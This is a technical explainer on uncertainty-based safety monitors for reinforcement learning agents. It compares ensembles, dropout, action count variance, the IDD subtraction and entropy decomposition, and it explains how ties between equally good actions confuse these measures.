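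An ordinary ensemble measures only epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to ignorance rather than chance. Each member estimates the average return. If a hidden car comes out of a side street in one run out of ten, well-trained members agree on an average that includes those runs, so their agreement doesn't mean the crossing is safe. To measure chance as well, the ensemble has to represent the range of possible outcomes.

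The ensemble quantile network measures both. Each member estimates the quantiles of the return instead of its average. The quantile $Z_\tau$ is the value that the return falls below with probability $\tau$, so the worst tenth of outcomes fall below $Z_{0.1}$. For $\tau = 0.1$, training penalises an estimate that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount, which pushes the estimate down until only a tenth of outcomes fall below it. Each member also has a fixed random partner, as before.

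For each state and action, the result is a grid of numbers, with one row per member $k$ and one column per quantile $\tau$. Hoel and colleagues compute two variances from it:

$$\text{chance: } \operatorname{Var}_\tau\big[\mathbb{E}_k[Z_{k,\tau}(s,a)]\big] \qquad \text{ignorance: } \operatorname{Var}_k\big[\mathbb{E}_\tau[Z_{k,\tau}(s,a)]\big]$$

The first averages over the members and then measures the spread across outcomes. The second averages over the outcomes and then measures the spread across members. An invented example with three members and four quantiles, in a task where crossing is worth 10 and a collision −10, shows the two extremes:

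| | Familiar crossing with a hidden side street | Unfamiliar crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | −10, 10, 10, 10 | 9, 9, 9, 9 |
| Member 2 | −10, 10, 10, 10 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Member 3 | −10, 10, 10, 10 | −4, −4, −4, −4 |
| Chance | 75 | 0 |
| Ignorance | 0 | 28.7 |

The ensemble members all predict a one-in-four risk of a crash at the familiar crossing, but at the unfamiliar one each predicts a different result with certainty. The zero for chance in the second column is not evidence of safety, because the members can't reliably estimate how much chance is involved in a situation absent from their training data. The trained agent relies on its decision only if both variances are below their thresholds.

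Hoel and colleagues tested this at a simulated intersection where obstacles hid part of the traffic. They programmed the other cars to ignore the truck, which produced more collisions and made the agents easier to compare. Each figure below is an average over five training runs, without any monitor:

| Agent | Measures | Collisions | Time to cross | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | neither | 4.0% | 31.7 s | 12 hours |
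| Quantile network | chance | 1.7% | 33.0 s | 24 hours |
| Ensemble with prior functions | ignorance | 1.5% | 38.0 s | 72 hours |
| Ensemble quantile network | both | 0.9% | 32.0 s | 96 hours |

In this test, the ensemble quantile network with a moderate limit on chance had collisions in 0.3% of episodes and took 47.2 seconds on average to cross. Adding a limit on ignorance, so that the truck also stopped in unfamiliar situations, reduced the collision rate to 0.0% and lengthened the average crossing by only 1.7 seconds. A stricter limit on chance alone also achieved 0.0%, but raised the average crossing time to 71.1 seconds.

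The team also raised the top speed of the other cars from 15 to 25 metres per second. Collisions increased sharply when there was no limit on epistemic uncertainty. A strict limit almost eliminated them for the ordinary ensemble, but more episodes ended with the truck still waiting at the intersection when time ran out. The ensemble quantile network gave similar results.

### Ensembles compared with dropout

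Training ten networks takes a lot of compute, so researchers looked early on for ways to get the same information from one. Monte Carlo dropout is the best-known attempt. It randomly switches off some of the network's units during both training and use. Running the same input through the network many times then gives slightly different outputs, and their spread is the uncertainty estimate.

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) compared two kinds of dropout with two bootstrapped ensembles, one of which had a prior function. The agent learned to travel from the left half of a small grid to the right half, and the researchers tested it on the reverse journey. In both ensembles, uncertainty on the familiar journey fell during training and stayed lower than uncertainty on the reverse journey throughout. With dropout,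 uncertainty was sometimes higher on the familiar journey than on the reverse one.

The researchers put numbers on the difference in their 2020 paper. They scored each method by its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of unfamiliar samples that raised an alarm. A perfect detector scores 1. The tasks were a gridworld and LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, each with five altered versions that differed more and more from training:

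| | Gridworld | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ensembles | 0.674 to 0.958 | up to 0.903 |
| Dropout with learned rates | 0.020 to 0.738 | 0.280 to 0.484 |

The ensembles' scores rose as the changes grew, while the dropout scores followed no clear pattern. Prior functions improved the ensembles' results on LunarLander. In the gridworld, returns also tended to be lower when the ensemble's uncertainty was higher, which suggests that the uncertainty tracked situations the agent handled badly.

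If half of the samples are unfamiliar, a detector that raises the alarm every time scores 0.667. The ensembles' lowest score, 0.674, came from the mildest change to the gridworld, so they may have been little better than a constant alarm for changes that small.

Osband and colleagues had already given a reason to expect poor uncertainty estimates from dropout. Duplicating every item in the training data changes neither the best dropout network nor its spread. If the dropout rate is fixed, the spread therefore can't be used to distinguish a situation that appeared once in training from one that appeared a thousand times. This doesn't fully explain the results, because one of the versions that Sedlmeier and colleagues tested learns its dropout rates from the data, and they had expected it to do better.

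### The cost of an ensemble, and cheaper versions

Ten members need not take ten times as long to train as one, because computers can train them in parallel. In the highway study, an ordinary DQN took 36 hours to train on a desktop computer and the ensemble took 72. The increase was larger in the 2021 study, from 12 hours to 72, and Hoel and colleagues say that they hadn't optimised their code. The ensemble also needs more computation in operation, because each member consists of a trainable network and a fixed one, so every decision requires the outputs of twenty networks. That is probably manageable for the small networks in these studies, which made one to four decisions per second, but it could be a problem for a large network that processes camera images.

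Sedlmeier and colleagues had all ten members share two hidden layers, with separate outputs on top, so the ensemble takes hardly more computation than one network. But if the shared layers fail to represent a strange obstacle, none of the ten outputs can reflect it.

BatchEnsemble is a compromise in which all members share one large table of weights in each layer, but each member has its own two short lists of numbers that rescale the layer's inputs and outputs. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, and an extra member adds only 512 numbers. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) compared it with full ensembles and dropout on tabular data and time series. They conclude that its uncertainty estimates match those of full ensembles and clearly beat those of dropout. They also cite a 2026 study by Zamyatin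 and colleagues that found BatchEnsemble worse than full ensembles at classifying images.

In one test, the researchers removed extreme cases from the training data of a dataset called California, then tested the models on those cases. Epistemic variance rose from 0.001 to 0.386 in the full ensemble but only from 0.001 to 0.073 in BatchEnsemble, although both made errors of similar size on the unfamiliar cases. If an engineer replaced a monitor's full ensemble with BatchEnsemble and kept the old threshold, the monitor could fail to raise many alarms. Dropout's variance also rose, from 0.013 to 0.176, so dropout doesn't always fail as it did in the gridworld.

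These newer experiments used supervised learning, where the correct answers stay fixed, whereas a Q-network's training targets keep changing and the agent's own actions determine which data it sees. The direct comparisons for reinforcement learning described here date from 2019 and 2020 and cover two small tasks. They are good evidence that bootstrapped ensembles beat dropout on those tasks, but they don't show whether a full ensemble is still the best way to measure uncertainty about value, or whether one of the versions that need less compute could safely replace it.

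## Counting the members' votes when several actions are equally good

A tie between two good moves barely affects the spread of Q-values, but a monitor can use that spread only if it has access to the values. Eilers and colleagues mention "encapsulated" agents, which take in an observation and return only an action. Other agents have no Q-values, such as those trained with policy-gradient methods that adjust action probabilities directly. Sedlmeier (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, lists as a limitation of the earlier uncertainty-based approach its restriction to value-based reinforcement learning.

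Engineers can sometimes avoid this problem by comparing value estimates instead of actions. Actor-critic algorithms train a policy together with a critic, a network that estimates the future reward from each state, and an ensemble of critics can disagree just as an ensemble of Q-networks can. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that if an agent has no critic, engineers can train a value network separately on the states, actions and rewards recorded during the agent's training. A team that receives only finished policies it cannot inspect, without rewards or a simulator, has to compare the actions.

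### Action count variance

Giving each action a number and calculating the variance doesn't work for separate choices such as up, down, left and right. Suppose the software codes up as 1, left as 2, right as 3 and down as 4. If half the members choose up and half choose right, their mean is 2, the code for left, which nobody chose and which leads away from the goal. The variance is 1, but it would be 2.25 for the same choices if the codes for right and down were swapped.

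In their 2022 paper, Eilers and colleagues proposed counting the votes instead. Each member votes for one action, and the action count variance (ACV) is the variance of the vote counts. With $K$ members, $A$ possible actions and $n_a$ votes for action $a$,

$$\text{ACV} = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a}\left(n_a - \frac{K}{A}\right)^2.$$

Ten members choosing among four moves cast 2.5 votes per move on average. If all ten vote for the same move, the ACV is $(7.5^2 + 3 \cdot 2.5^2)/4 = 18.75$. Other splits give lower values:

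| Votes for the four moves | ACV |
|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 18.75 |
| 9, 1, 0, 0 | 14.25 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 6.75 |
| 6, 4, 0, 0 | 6.75 |
| 5, 5, 0, 0 | 6.25 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.25 |

A high ACV indicates that the members agree, whereas a high variance of Q-values indicates that they disagree. An engineer could easily replace the Q-value variance with the ACV in code and forget to reverse the alarm rule. The monitor would then raise the alarm when all the members agreed and do nothing when their votes scattered. Under the rule that Eilers and colleagues give, the system follows the learned policy only while the ACV is above a threshold and otherwise switches to the fallback.

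Their rule still picks the action with the highest mean Q-value, but sealed policies can't provide Q-values, so a majority vote is a natural substitute. In *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), Bykovets, Metz and colleagues had each member vote for its most probable action and broke ties at random. In preliminary experiments, this worked slightly better than averaging the members' probabilities.

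The ACV also depends on the size of the ensemble. Its maximum is $K^2(A-1)/A^2$, which with four actions is 18.75 for ten members but only about 4.7 for five. A threshold of 5 might be reasonable for ten members, but with five it would trigger the alarm at every step.

A low threshold can distinguish some ties from random guessing. If two moves are equally good and every member votes for one of them, the ACV of ten members can't fall below 6.25. If the ten members chose among all four moves at random, the ACV would average about 1.9 and reach 6.25 only about 2% of the time. A threshold slightly below 6.25 would therefore flag most random guessing without flagging any such two-way tie.

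Instead of guessing at random in an unfamiliar situation, members might split evenly between driving into a strange obstacle and going round it, which also gives an ACV of 6.25. A harmless tie between three moves can lower the ACV to 2.25. The ACV also can't distinguish a clear majority for one move from a close split between two, since votes of 7-1-1-1 and 6-4-0-0 both give 6.75. It measures only how concentrated the votes are, and a tie can scatter them as much as a lack of training can.

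### Low agreement where nothing is dangerous

Eilers and colleagues set up a gridworld scene in which a line of familiar obstacles ran through the centre and led up to the goal. They placed the agent on each square in turn, calculated the ACV and coloured the square bright for agreement or dark for disagreement.

This scene contained nothing unfamiliar, but the map still had dark areas, where agreement was low. Some lay along the diagonals leading to the goal. Another was the point to the left of the obstacle line, where the agent can go around the obstacles equally easily above or below. A monitor that treated low agreement as a sign of danger would stop the agent in all these places.

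The diagonals are a little surprising, because ties should be much more common. Wherever the goal is above and to the right with nothing in the way, moving up and moving right leave the same number of steps. This includes many squares off the diagonal, such as the one in the earlier worked example. The members presumably share a tendency, such as covering the longer distance first, which doesn't determine the move when the two distances are equal. If so, the members can agree on a move even though another is just as good, and the ties the monitor detects depend on the tendencies that training happened to produce.

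The researchers then added an unfamiliar obstacle directly above the middle of the line. Agreement fell, especially around the obstacle, but the dark areas from the original scene remained. When they put a familiar obstacle in the same place, the map looked much more like the original. The obstacle's unfamiliarity therefore affected the votes, beyond the effect of having something in the way.

In another scene, Eilers and colleagues moved the unfamiliar obstacle to the upper middle of the grid, where ties had already lowered agreement. Low agreement there could come from the ties or from the obstacle, and the uncorrected ACV can't distinguish between them. Their correction subtracts the present scene's ACV from the ACV in a similar familiar scene.

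### Why the average of two good actions can be dangerous

Continuous actions, such as steering angles, can be averaged, and Eilers and colleagues suggest calculating their variance directly. But equally good actions still cause problems. Suppose a car is heading for a tree, and five members steer 20 degrees left while the other five steer 20 degrees right. Both choices are safe, yet the standard deviation is 20 degrees, which looks alarming. The mean is zero, so averaging the angles would steer the car into the tree.

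Bykovets and colleagues found an example of this in Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot with continuous actions. They trained members independently and combined groups of four by averaging their actions. A single member earned a reward of about 171, but the combined policy earned 0.38, which the researchers attribute to incoherent behaviour caused by averaging. On a simulated walking robot, the reward fell only from 445 to 436. The size of the loss probably depends on whether the members have learned similar ways of moving.

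Similar problems arise in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert's actions instead of maximizing reward. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) uses the example of a path that splits to go clockwise or counter-clockwise round a circle. Over 100 runs, the standard deviation of the members' actions distinguished unfamiliar places from familiar ones along either path. It failed at the fork, where the members had plenty of training data but their actions went in different directions.

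They also tested two ways for a robot to decide when it is uncertain enough to ask a human for help. One measured the variance of five policies' actions. The other used a single diffusion policy, which generates an action by starting with random noise and gradually removing it. To check an action, the robot adds noise to it and measures how accurately the network predicts that noise. The prediction error should be small for any action that resembles the demonstrations, whichever route it belongs to.

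The researchers trained the policies to succeed about half the time and ran 100 episodes per task. Across the simulated tasks with camera input, the single-policy method's F1 score for predicting failure was 42.7% higher on average. Ties may not explain the whole gap, because the two methods also differ in other ways.

A tie between equally good actions can cause a missed alarm as well as a false one, because the members may agree on a bad compromise. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) trains five members to predict an expert's steering and speed by minimising squared error. If the expert passes a tree on the left half the time and on the right the other half, and nothing in the image indicates which, the prediction with the smallest squared error is straight ahead, into the tree. All five members could learn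 this prediction, so their variance would be low and would not trigger an alarm.

That study also measures disagreement in a way that can hide a split. For an action $a$ made up of a steering value and a speed value, its uncertainty is

$$u(s,a) = a^{\top}\,\Sigma(s)\,a,$$

where $\Sigma(s)$ is the covariance matrix of the members' predictions. Only disagreement in the direction of $a$ counts. If zero steering means straight ahead, the steering part of $a$ is zero for a car that drives straight on, so disagreement about steering drops out of the formula. If the members agree on the speed but split between left and right, driving straight at the tree has an uncertainty of zero. The study sets its cutoff at the 98th percentile of the uncertainty in the expert's data and uses the result as a reward for training another policy, so this policy could earn the full reward for driving at the tree.

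### Policies and values compared in video streaming

In the best-known direct comparison, *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rotman, Schapira and Tamar tested monitors for the video-streaming controller Pensieve. Pensieve chooses one of six quality levels for each four-second piece of video. The score rewards high quality and penalises pauses and abrupt changes in quality. After an alarm, the system switches to Buffer-Based, a simple rule that performs well across many kinds of network.

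The researchers compared three signals:

- **Novel inputs.** A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around most of the training data, checks whether recent network speeds fall outside it.
- **Disagreeing policies.** Five agents, trained from different random weights, each give a probability for every quality level. The monitor measures how far these probabilities are from their average.
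- **Disagreeing values.** Five value networks estimate the future reward of one agent's policy, and the monitor measures how far their estimates are from the average.

For both ensembles, the monitor discards the two outputs farthest from the average and uses the remaining three. It then measures how much the disagreement varied over the last five steps and raises the alarm if this variation stays too high, so a large but steady disagreement wouldn't trigger it.

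Comparing monitors is only fair if they are equally cautious, so Rotman and colleagues adjusted the thresholds of the two ensembles until their streaming quality on familiar data matched the novelty detector's. All three versions did better than Buffer-Based on that data, but occasional unnecessary alarms made them worse than Pensieve without a monitor.

The team had six sets of network speeds, two recorded on mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four generated artificially. They trained on each set and tested on each of the other five, which gave 30 mismatched pairs. To compare results across pairs, they scaled the scores so that a controller acting at random got 0 and Buffer-Based got 1.

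Disagreement between policies gave the worst protection. Its average score was below zero and its lowest score was well below those of the other two monitors, but its median was slightly higher than theirs. It therefore seems to have worked in typical cases and failed very badly in a few, which is a poor pattern for a safety measure. The novelty detector had the highest average and the highest minimum score, although it took less than eight seconds to train, compared with about eight hours for each agent. The value ensemble had the highest maximum score.

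Rotman and colleagues conjecture that the five agents had each learned a different good policy. If so, the agents would disagree even on familiar data, and the policy monitor would need a high threshold to match the other monitors' performance there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disagreement on familiar data often reaches 0.3 among the agents but only 0.05 among the value networks. The thresholds might then be 0.35 and 0.1. An unfamiliar network that raises disagreement to 0.25 in both groups would trigger the value monitor but not the policy monitor.

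This explanation is plausible and fits the gridworld results, but the study doesn't test it. The paper gives no figures for how much the agents disagreed on familiar data and doesn't check whether the disagreements were between equally good actions.

The two ensembles also differed in more than whether actions or values were compared. The value networks all evaluated the same policy, so they had one right answer to converge on, while the agents were free to learn different behaviour. The researchers give this as the reason the value ensemble avoided the problem.

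The policy monitor did not count votes either. If one agent gives two quality levels probabilities of 51% and 49%, and another gives them 49% and 51%, their votes are opposite but their probabilities hardly differ. Comparing probabilities should therefore be less sensitive to ties than counting votes, as long as each agent gives the tied actions similar probabilities. The advantage disappears if the agents choose different actions and each gives its own choice a high probability.

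### Later evidence on the conjecture

In the closest later test, Bykovets and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular actor-critic algorithm, on four simulated robots and four Atari games. To produce unfamiliar states, they altered the physics for the robots and used advanced game levels that the agents had never reached. They scored each measure by how well it ranked unfamiliar states above familiar ones, with 0.5 again equal to guessing.

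In their main experiment, the members trained on shared experience. For four of the tasks, they also trained members independently, which is closer to what Rotman and colleagues did with their agents:

| | Shared experience: values | Shared experience: policies | Independent: values | Independent: policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Swimmer | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
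| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Space Invaders | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

When the ensemble members shared experience, neither measure was consistently better. Policy disagreement scored higher on three of the eight tasks, value disagreement on four, and they tied on one. The high Walker2d scores are misleading because the ensemble had collapsed into behaviour that varied very little, so almost anything else was easy to recognise as unfamiliar. The ensembles with shared experience also learned most tasks badly, so their results may not carry over to competent policies.

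With independent training, policy disagreement scored higher than value disagreement on all four tasks, the reverse of the video-streaming result. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because each value network here estimated values for its own agent's policy, so the networks could correctly give different values for the same familiar state. All four value scores are below 0.5, so value disagreement tended to be higher in familiar states than in unfamiliar ones. Bykovets and colleagues attribute the unreliable estimates to agents learning significantly different policies and value functions. This supports one part of the conjecture, that independently trained agents diverge enough to make a monitor unreliable, and suggests that value estimates lose their advantage unless they all refer to one policy.

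The evidence is limited, since each independent member had only a quarter of the usual experience. The five test ensembles also overlap heavily, because each consists of the same five agents with a different one left out.

Newer work doesn't settle the question either, because the disagreement detector that Mittag and colleagues tested in 2026 compares predictions of the next state, not choices of action. To test the conjecture directly, researchers would need to take several agents that perform equally well on familiar data and count how often they choose different actions of equal value. They could then leave those situations out when setting the threshold. If this made the policy monitor as reliable as the value monitor, it would be good evidence for the conjecture.

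## Separating equally good actions from unfamiliar situations

The members' votes can scatter, lowering the action count variance (ACV), because several actions are equally good or because the scene contains an unfamiliar object. Eilers and colleagues distinguish these causes by comparing the scene with a familiar version of it, a comparison they call the delta to in-distribution (IDD). If the votes scatter just as much in the familiar version, equally good actions are the likely cause. If they scatter only when the unfamiliar object is present, the object is probably the cause.

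### Subtracting the familiar scene

The monitor goes through four steps:

1. Count the members' votes in the present scene and calculate the ACV.
2. Edit the agent's input so that a familiar obstacle stands where the unfamiliar one was, and leave everything else alone.
3. Give the edited input to the same members and calculate the ACV again.
4. Subtract the present ACV from the familiar one, and raise the alarm if the result is above a threshold.

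As a formula,

$$\text{IDD} = \text{ACV}_{\text{familiar}} - \text{ACV}_{\text{present}}.$$

The order of the subtraction is easy to get wrong. The natural approach is to take the uncertainty in the present scene and subtract the uncertainty that was there anyway. But the ACV falls as uncertainty rises, so the uncertainty is some constant $C$ minus the ACV, and the subtraction becomes

$$(C - \text{ACV}_{\text{present}}) - (C - \text{ACV}_{\text{familiar}}) = \text{ACV}_{\text{familiar}} - \text{ACV}_{\text{present}}.$$

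The constant cancels and the two terms swap places, so a high IDD means high uncertainty. The alarm rule is therefore the reverse of the one for the plain ACV.

Here are five invented cases for the ensemble of ten members, with votes in the order up, right, down, left:

| Situation | Votes with a familiar obstacle | Votes with the unfamiliar one | IDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear path that becomes confusing | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 18.75 − 0.25 = 18.5 |
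| Harmless diagonal | 5, 5, 0, 0 | 5, 5, 0, 0 | 6.25 − 6.25 = 0 |
| Diagonal beside the unfamiliar obstacle | 5, 5, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 6.25 − 0.25 = 6 |
| All members go round the familiar obstacle but into the unfamiliar one | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 0, 0 | 18.75 − 18.75 = 0 |
| Members split over which way to go round, but all go into the unfamiliar obstacle | 5, 0, 5, 0 | 0, 10, 0, 0 | 6.25 − 18.75 = −12.5 |

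Suppose the threshold is 8, so that two of the ten members can switch to the same other move on a clear path without triggering an alarm. The monitor handles the first two cases correctly but misses the other three. It raises the alarm on the path that became confusing and does not raise it on the harmless diagonal, which the plain ACV would have flagged at any threshold above 6.25.

### What the subtraction misses

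In the third case the members disagree as much as in the first, but the IDD is smaller because they agreed less in the familiar scene. The IDD cannot exceed the ACV of the familiar scene, so the monitor is less sensitive in places with more good alternatives. When three actions are equally good and the familiar votes split 4-3-3-0, the largest possible IDD is 2.

Lowering the threshold has limited benefit. At a threshold of 5, two dissenting members are enough to trigger the alarm on a clear path, but on the diagonal the votes would have to be spread almost evenly over all four moves. Even if every member guessed at random on the diagonal, the IDD would exceed 5 only about 28% of the time. Dividing the IDD by the familiar ACV would put the two places on one scale (0.99 for the clear path and 0.96 for the diagonal), but when the familiar ACV is small, one or two changed votes move this ratio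 a lot.

The last two cases in the table are more dangerous because all ten members drive into the obstacle. The ACV doesn't depend on which move the members vote for, so a unanimous switch from a safe move to a fatal one leaves it unchanged. In the final case, agreement even rises. Eilers and colleagues tried setting negative values to zero and taking their absolute value, but don't report which worked better. With the absolute value, −12.5 would trigger an alarm, but the unanimous switch would still score 0.

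Counting how many members change their vote when the obstacle is swapped would catch both of these cases, because all ten change. It would also flag members that only switched from one good action to another. If the members also drive into the familiar obstacle, no comparison between the two scenes will show a problem.

The subtraction can also fail to remove false alarms. The gridworld maps suggested that members often agree on one move even when another is just as good. If the unfamiliar obstacle changes the votes from 10-0-0-0 to 5-5-0-0, the IDD is 12.5 and triggers an alarm, even if both moves are still safe.

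### Finding the familiar counterpart

Step 2 requires knowing which object is unfamiliar. That was easy in the gridworld, because Eilers and colleagues placed exactly one unknown obstacle and knew its position. On a real vehicle, a separate detector would have to find the object first.

If such a detector exists, the vehicle could stop whenever it finds something new, without comparing votes. The vote comparison could still reduce unnecessary stops, since many unfamiliar objects don't affect the next move. Used this way, it filters the detector's alarms and can't catch anything the detector missed. Some changes, such as a slippery floor or a delayed sensor reading, also involve no object to replace, so the monitor would have no familiar scene for comparison.

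Someone also has to choose the replacement. Eilers and colleagues tried both a known obstacle and an empty square, which measure different things. Suppose an obstacle blocks the direct path, and the routes above and below it are equally good. If an empty square replaces the obstacle, all ten members go straight on, so the IDD is 18.75 − 6.25 = 12.5. Any obstacle would cause this alarm, even a familiar one. If a known obstacle is the replacement, the IDD is 0. On a road, the nearest familiar counterpart of a fallen lamp post might be a parked car, a kerb or a branch, and each could give a different result.

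When the input is a camera image, editing it is another source of error. If the edited image looks unnatural, the members' votes may scatter on it too. This lowers the familiar ACV and therefore the IDD, which makes missed alarms more likely.

Eilers and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They call the resulting indication of the danger zone "not totally sharp", and they leave to future work how to find a familiar scene that is near enough and how to extend the method to realistic environments. Still, the subtraction reduced missed alarms in their grid by more than a third, with about the same rate of false alarms.

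The 2022 workshop paper had already introduced the IDD, with heatmaps of several gridworld scenes. In its conference listing, Eilers and colleagues claim that the method "will indicate" potentially unsafe states near unseen elements. In the abstract that Fraunhofer published, they claim only that it "is able to" indicate them, which fits the later admission better. The 2023 paper calls the earlier experiments more extensive but doesn't give the number of ensemble members. Because the ACV depends on that number, readers can't work out how many dissenting votes it took to raise an alarm. The examples here assume ten members.

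### Comparing values instead of votes

A team with access to value estimates can avoid the tie problem without constructing a familiar scene. For example, it can use several networks to estimate the value of one fixed policy, as Rotman and colleagues did for video streaming. These networks don't choose actions, so they can't disagree about which action to take.

*Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* describes how to get several value estimates from one value network if the agent has also learned a world model, which predicts the next state and reward. The first estimate is the network's value for the current state. Each of the others comes from simulating one or more steps in the world model, then adding the discounted predicted rewards to the discounted value of the final state. If the value network and world model are both well learned, the estimates match.

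In the earlier example with the goal three moves away, the direct estimate is 79.1. One simulated step gives $-1 + 0.9 \cdot 89 = 79.1$, and two give $-1 - 0.9 + 0.81 \cdot 100 = 79.1$. Beside a strange obstacle, the direct estimate might be 70, while one simulated step leads to a state valued at 50 and the next to a state valued at 95. The three estimates are then 70, 44 and about 75, and their spread can serve as the warning signal. This ensemble needs only one value function and one model, while a conventional ensemble needs more parameters for every member. But a mistake in either the value function or the model affects most of the estimates, so the estimates are far from independent.

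Another option is to keep the voting members but check whether they consider the rival actions almost equally good. A related measure exists for classifiers. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions*, take the two most probable classes and divide the gap between their mean probabilities by the sum of their standard deviations across members:

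$$\frac{\mu(i) - \mu(j)}{\sigma(i) + \sigma(j)}$$

A low ratio means that the ensemble can't separate the two classes, and the classifier should abstain. This works for classification because only one label is right, but it fails for a policy when two actions are equally good. With Q-values in place of probabilities, the tie between "up" and "right" has means of 79.1 each and standard deviations of 0.1, so the ratio is 0. Beside the strange obstacle, the means might be 58 and 56 with standard deviations of 20 and 22, for a ratio of 0.05. Both would count as uncertain, although only the second is a cause for concern.

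A better check for a policy might be how much each member expects to lose by accepting the chosen action $a^*$ instead of its own favourite:

$$\ell_k = \max_a Q_k(s,a) - Q_k(s,a^*)$$

At the tie, a member with Q-values of 79.2 for "up" and 79.0 for "right" estimates a loss of only 0.2 if the ensemble goes right. Beside the obstacle, one member might have Q-values of 85 for "right" and 40 for "up", while another has 22 and 71. If the ensemble goes right, the second member estimates a loss of 49. When every member's estimated loss is small, the votes differ only over actions of nearly equal value. The monitor would still have to check the spread of Q-values, because the members might all rank the same action highest but give very different estimates of its value.

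"Nearly equal" needs a tolerance, and a fixed one doesn't work everywhere. In the gridworld example, a wasted move lowers the Q-value by about 16.9 when the goal is three moves away, but only by about 4.3 when it is sixteen moves away, because of discounting. With a tolerance of 5, the monitor would count a move in the wrong direction as an equally good alternative whenever the agent was far from the goal.

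### Splitting entropy within and between members

If each member gives a probability for every action, the standard tool for separating the two causes of disagreement is entropy. The entropy of a set of probabilities,

$$H(p) = -\sum_a p(a) \log_2 p(a),$$

is 0 bits when one action is certain, 1 bit when two are equally likely and 2 bits when four are. Let $p_k$ be the probabilities from member $k$ and $\bar p$ their average over all $K$ members. The total then splits into two parts:

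$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k)}_{\text{within members}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{between members}}$$

The first part measures how undecided the members are individually, and researchers usually read it as aleatoric uncertainty. The second, $I$, is whatever remains. It is positive only if the members give different probabilities, and researchers read it as epistemic uncertainty. The hope is that harmless ties end up in the first part and unfamiliar situations in the second. Whether they do depends on how the members behave:

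| Situation | Total | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie; every member gives "up" and "right" 50% each | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tie; half the members are certain of "up", half of "right" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Strange obstacle; half are certain of going round, half of going straight into it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Strange obstacle; every member gives all four moves 25% | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The method works as intended in the first and third rows. But the second and third rows have identical numbers, although one is a harmless tie and the other could end in a collision. In the fourth row, the between-member term is zero even though no member has learned what to do.

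Policies that return only an action always produce results like those in the second or third row. Each member's vote is treated as a probability of 100% for the action it chose, so the within-member term is zero and all disagreement is counted as epistemic. The split can therefore help only if each member has learned that both actions are good and gives them similar probabilities.

A softmax can convert each member's Q-values into action probabilities, giving similar values similar probabilities. At the standard temperature of 1, Q-values of 79.2 and 79.0 become about 55% and 45%. If half the members favor one action by this margin and half favor the other, the between-member term is only about 0.007 bits. If one member assigns the two actions values of 85 and 40 and another assigns them 22 and 71, the term is 1 bit. But these results depend on the temperature, which sets how strongly differences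 in value affect the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.01, a difference of 0.2 produces near certainty, and the harmless tie again looks like ignorance.

Critics doubt that the two terms measure what their names suggest, even for ordinary classification. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues trained image classifiers on smaller and smaller fractions of the training data, which should raise epistemic uncertainty. For ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, the between-member term rose from 0.07 with all the data to 0.33 with 2%, but fell to 0.23 with 1%. The estimate also depended heavily on the method. On handwritten digits with 1% of the data, a deep ensemble gave 0.017 and a Laplace approximation, which samples variations of one trained network, gave 0.77.

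The between-member term also depends on the number of networks in the ensemble. With all the CIFAR10 data, it fell from 0.071 with ten networks to 0.059 with five, while the within-member term stayed the same. Wimmer and colleagues consider their results fairly robust to ensemble size. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but a team that halved its ensemble would probably have to set a new alarm threshold.

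Schweighofer and co-workers raise a more theoretical objection. As Gillis and colleagues summarise it, the entropy split mistakenly treats the average of the members' predictions as the true predictive distribution. Schweighofer's group proposed comparing the members in pairs instead. That may be a sounder measure of disagreement, but it wouldn't solve the tie problem, because the predictions of two members that confidently choose different good actions are still far apart.

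The between-member term can also almost disappear. Gillis and colleagues trained ensembles of 100 classifiers that shared everything except their last layer. After long training, some of these ensembles converged on effectively a single model, with almost no variance between members. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* reports a similar effect in a simple regression task with ten members, each an average over several networks. The members disagreed less as the number of networks in each one increased.

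### Robot policies with many valid motions

Researchers working on robot arms have faced the same problem more recently, and on more realistic tasks. They mostly train policies to imitate human demonstrations, often using diffusion or the related technique of flow matching, both of which generate actions starting from random noise. Because people do the same job in different ways, a single policy can generate several good motions for the same scene, depending on the starting noise. The disagreement is then between samples from one policy rather than between ensemble members.

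Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) look for inconsistency over time in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*. A robot may plan to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but it shouldn't keep switching between the two. Their policies plan a sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. The detector, STAC, samples many plans each time and measures how much the distribution over the overlapping actions has changed since the previous round of planning. It adds up these changes during the run and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold set on successful runs. If half the samples go left and half go right both times, the change is small, however large the variance.

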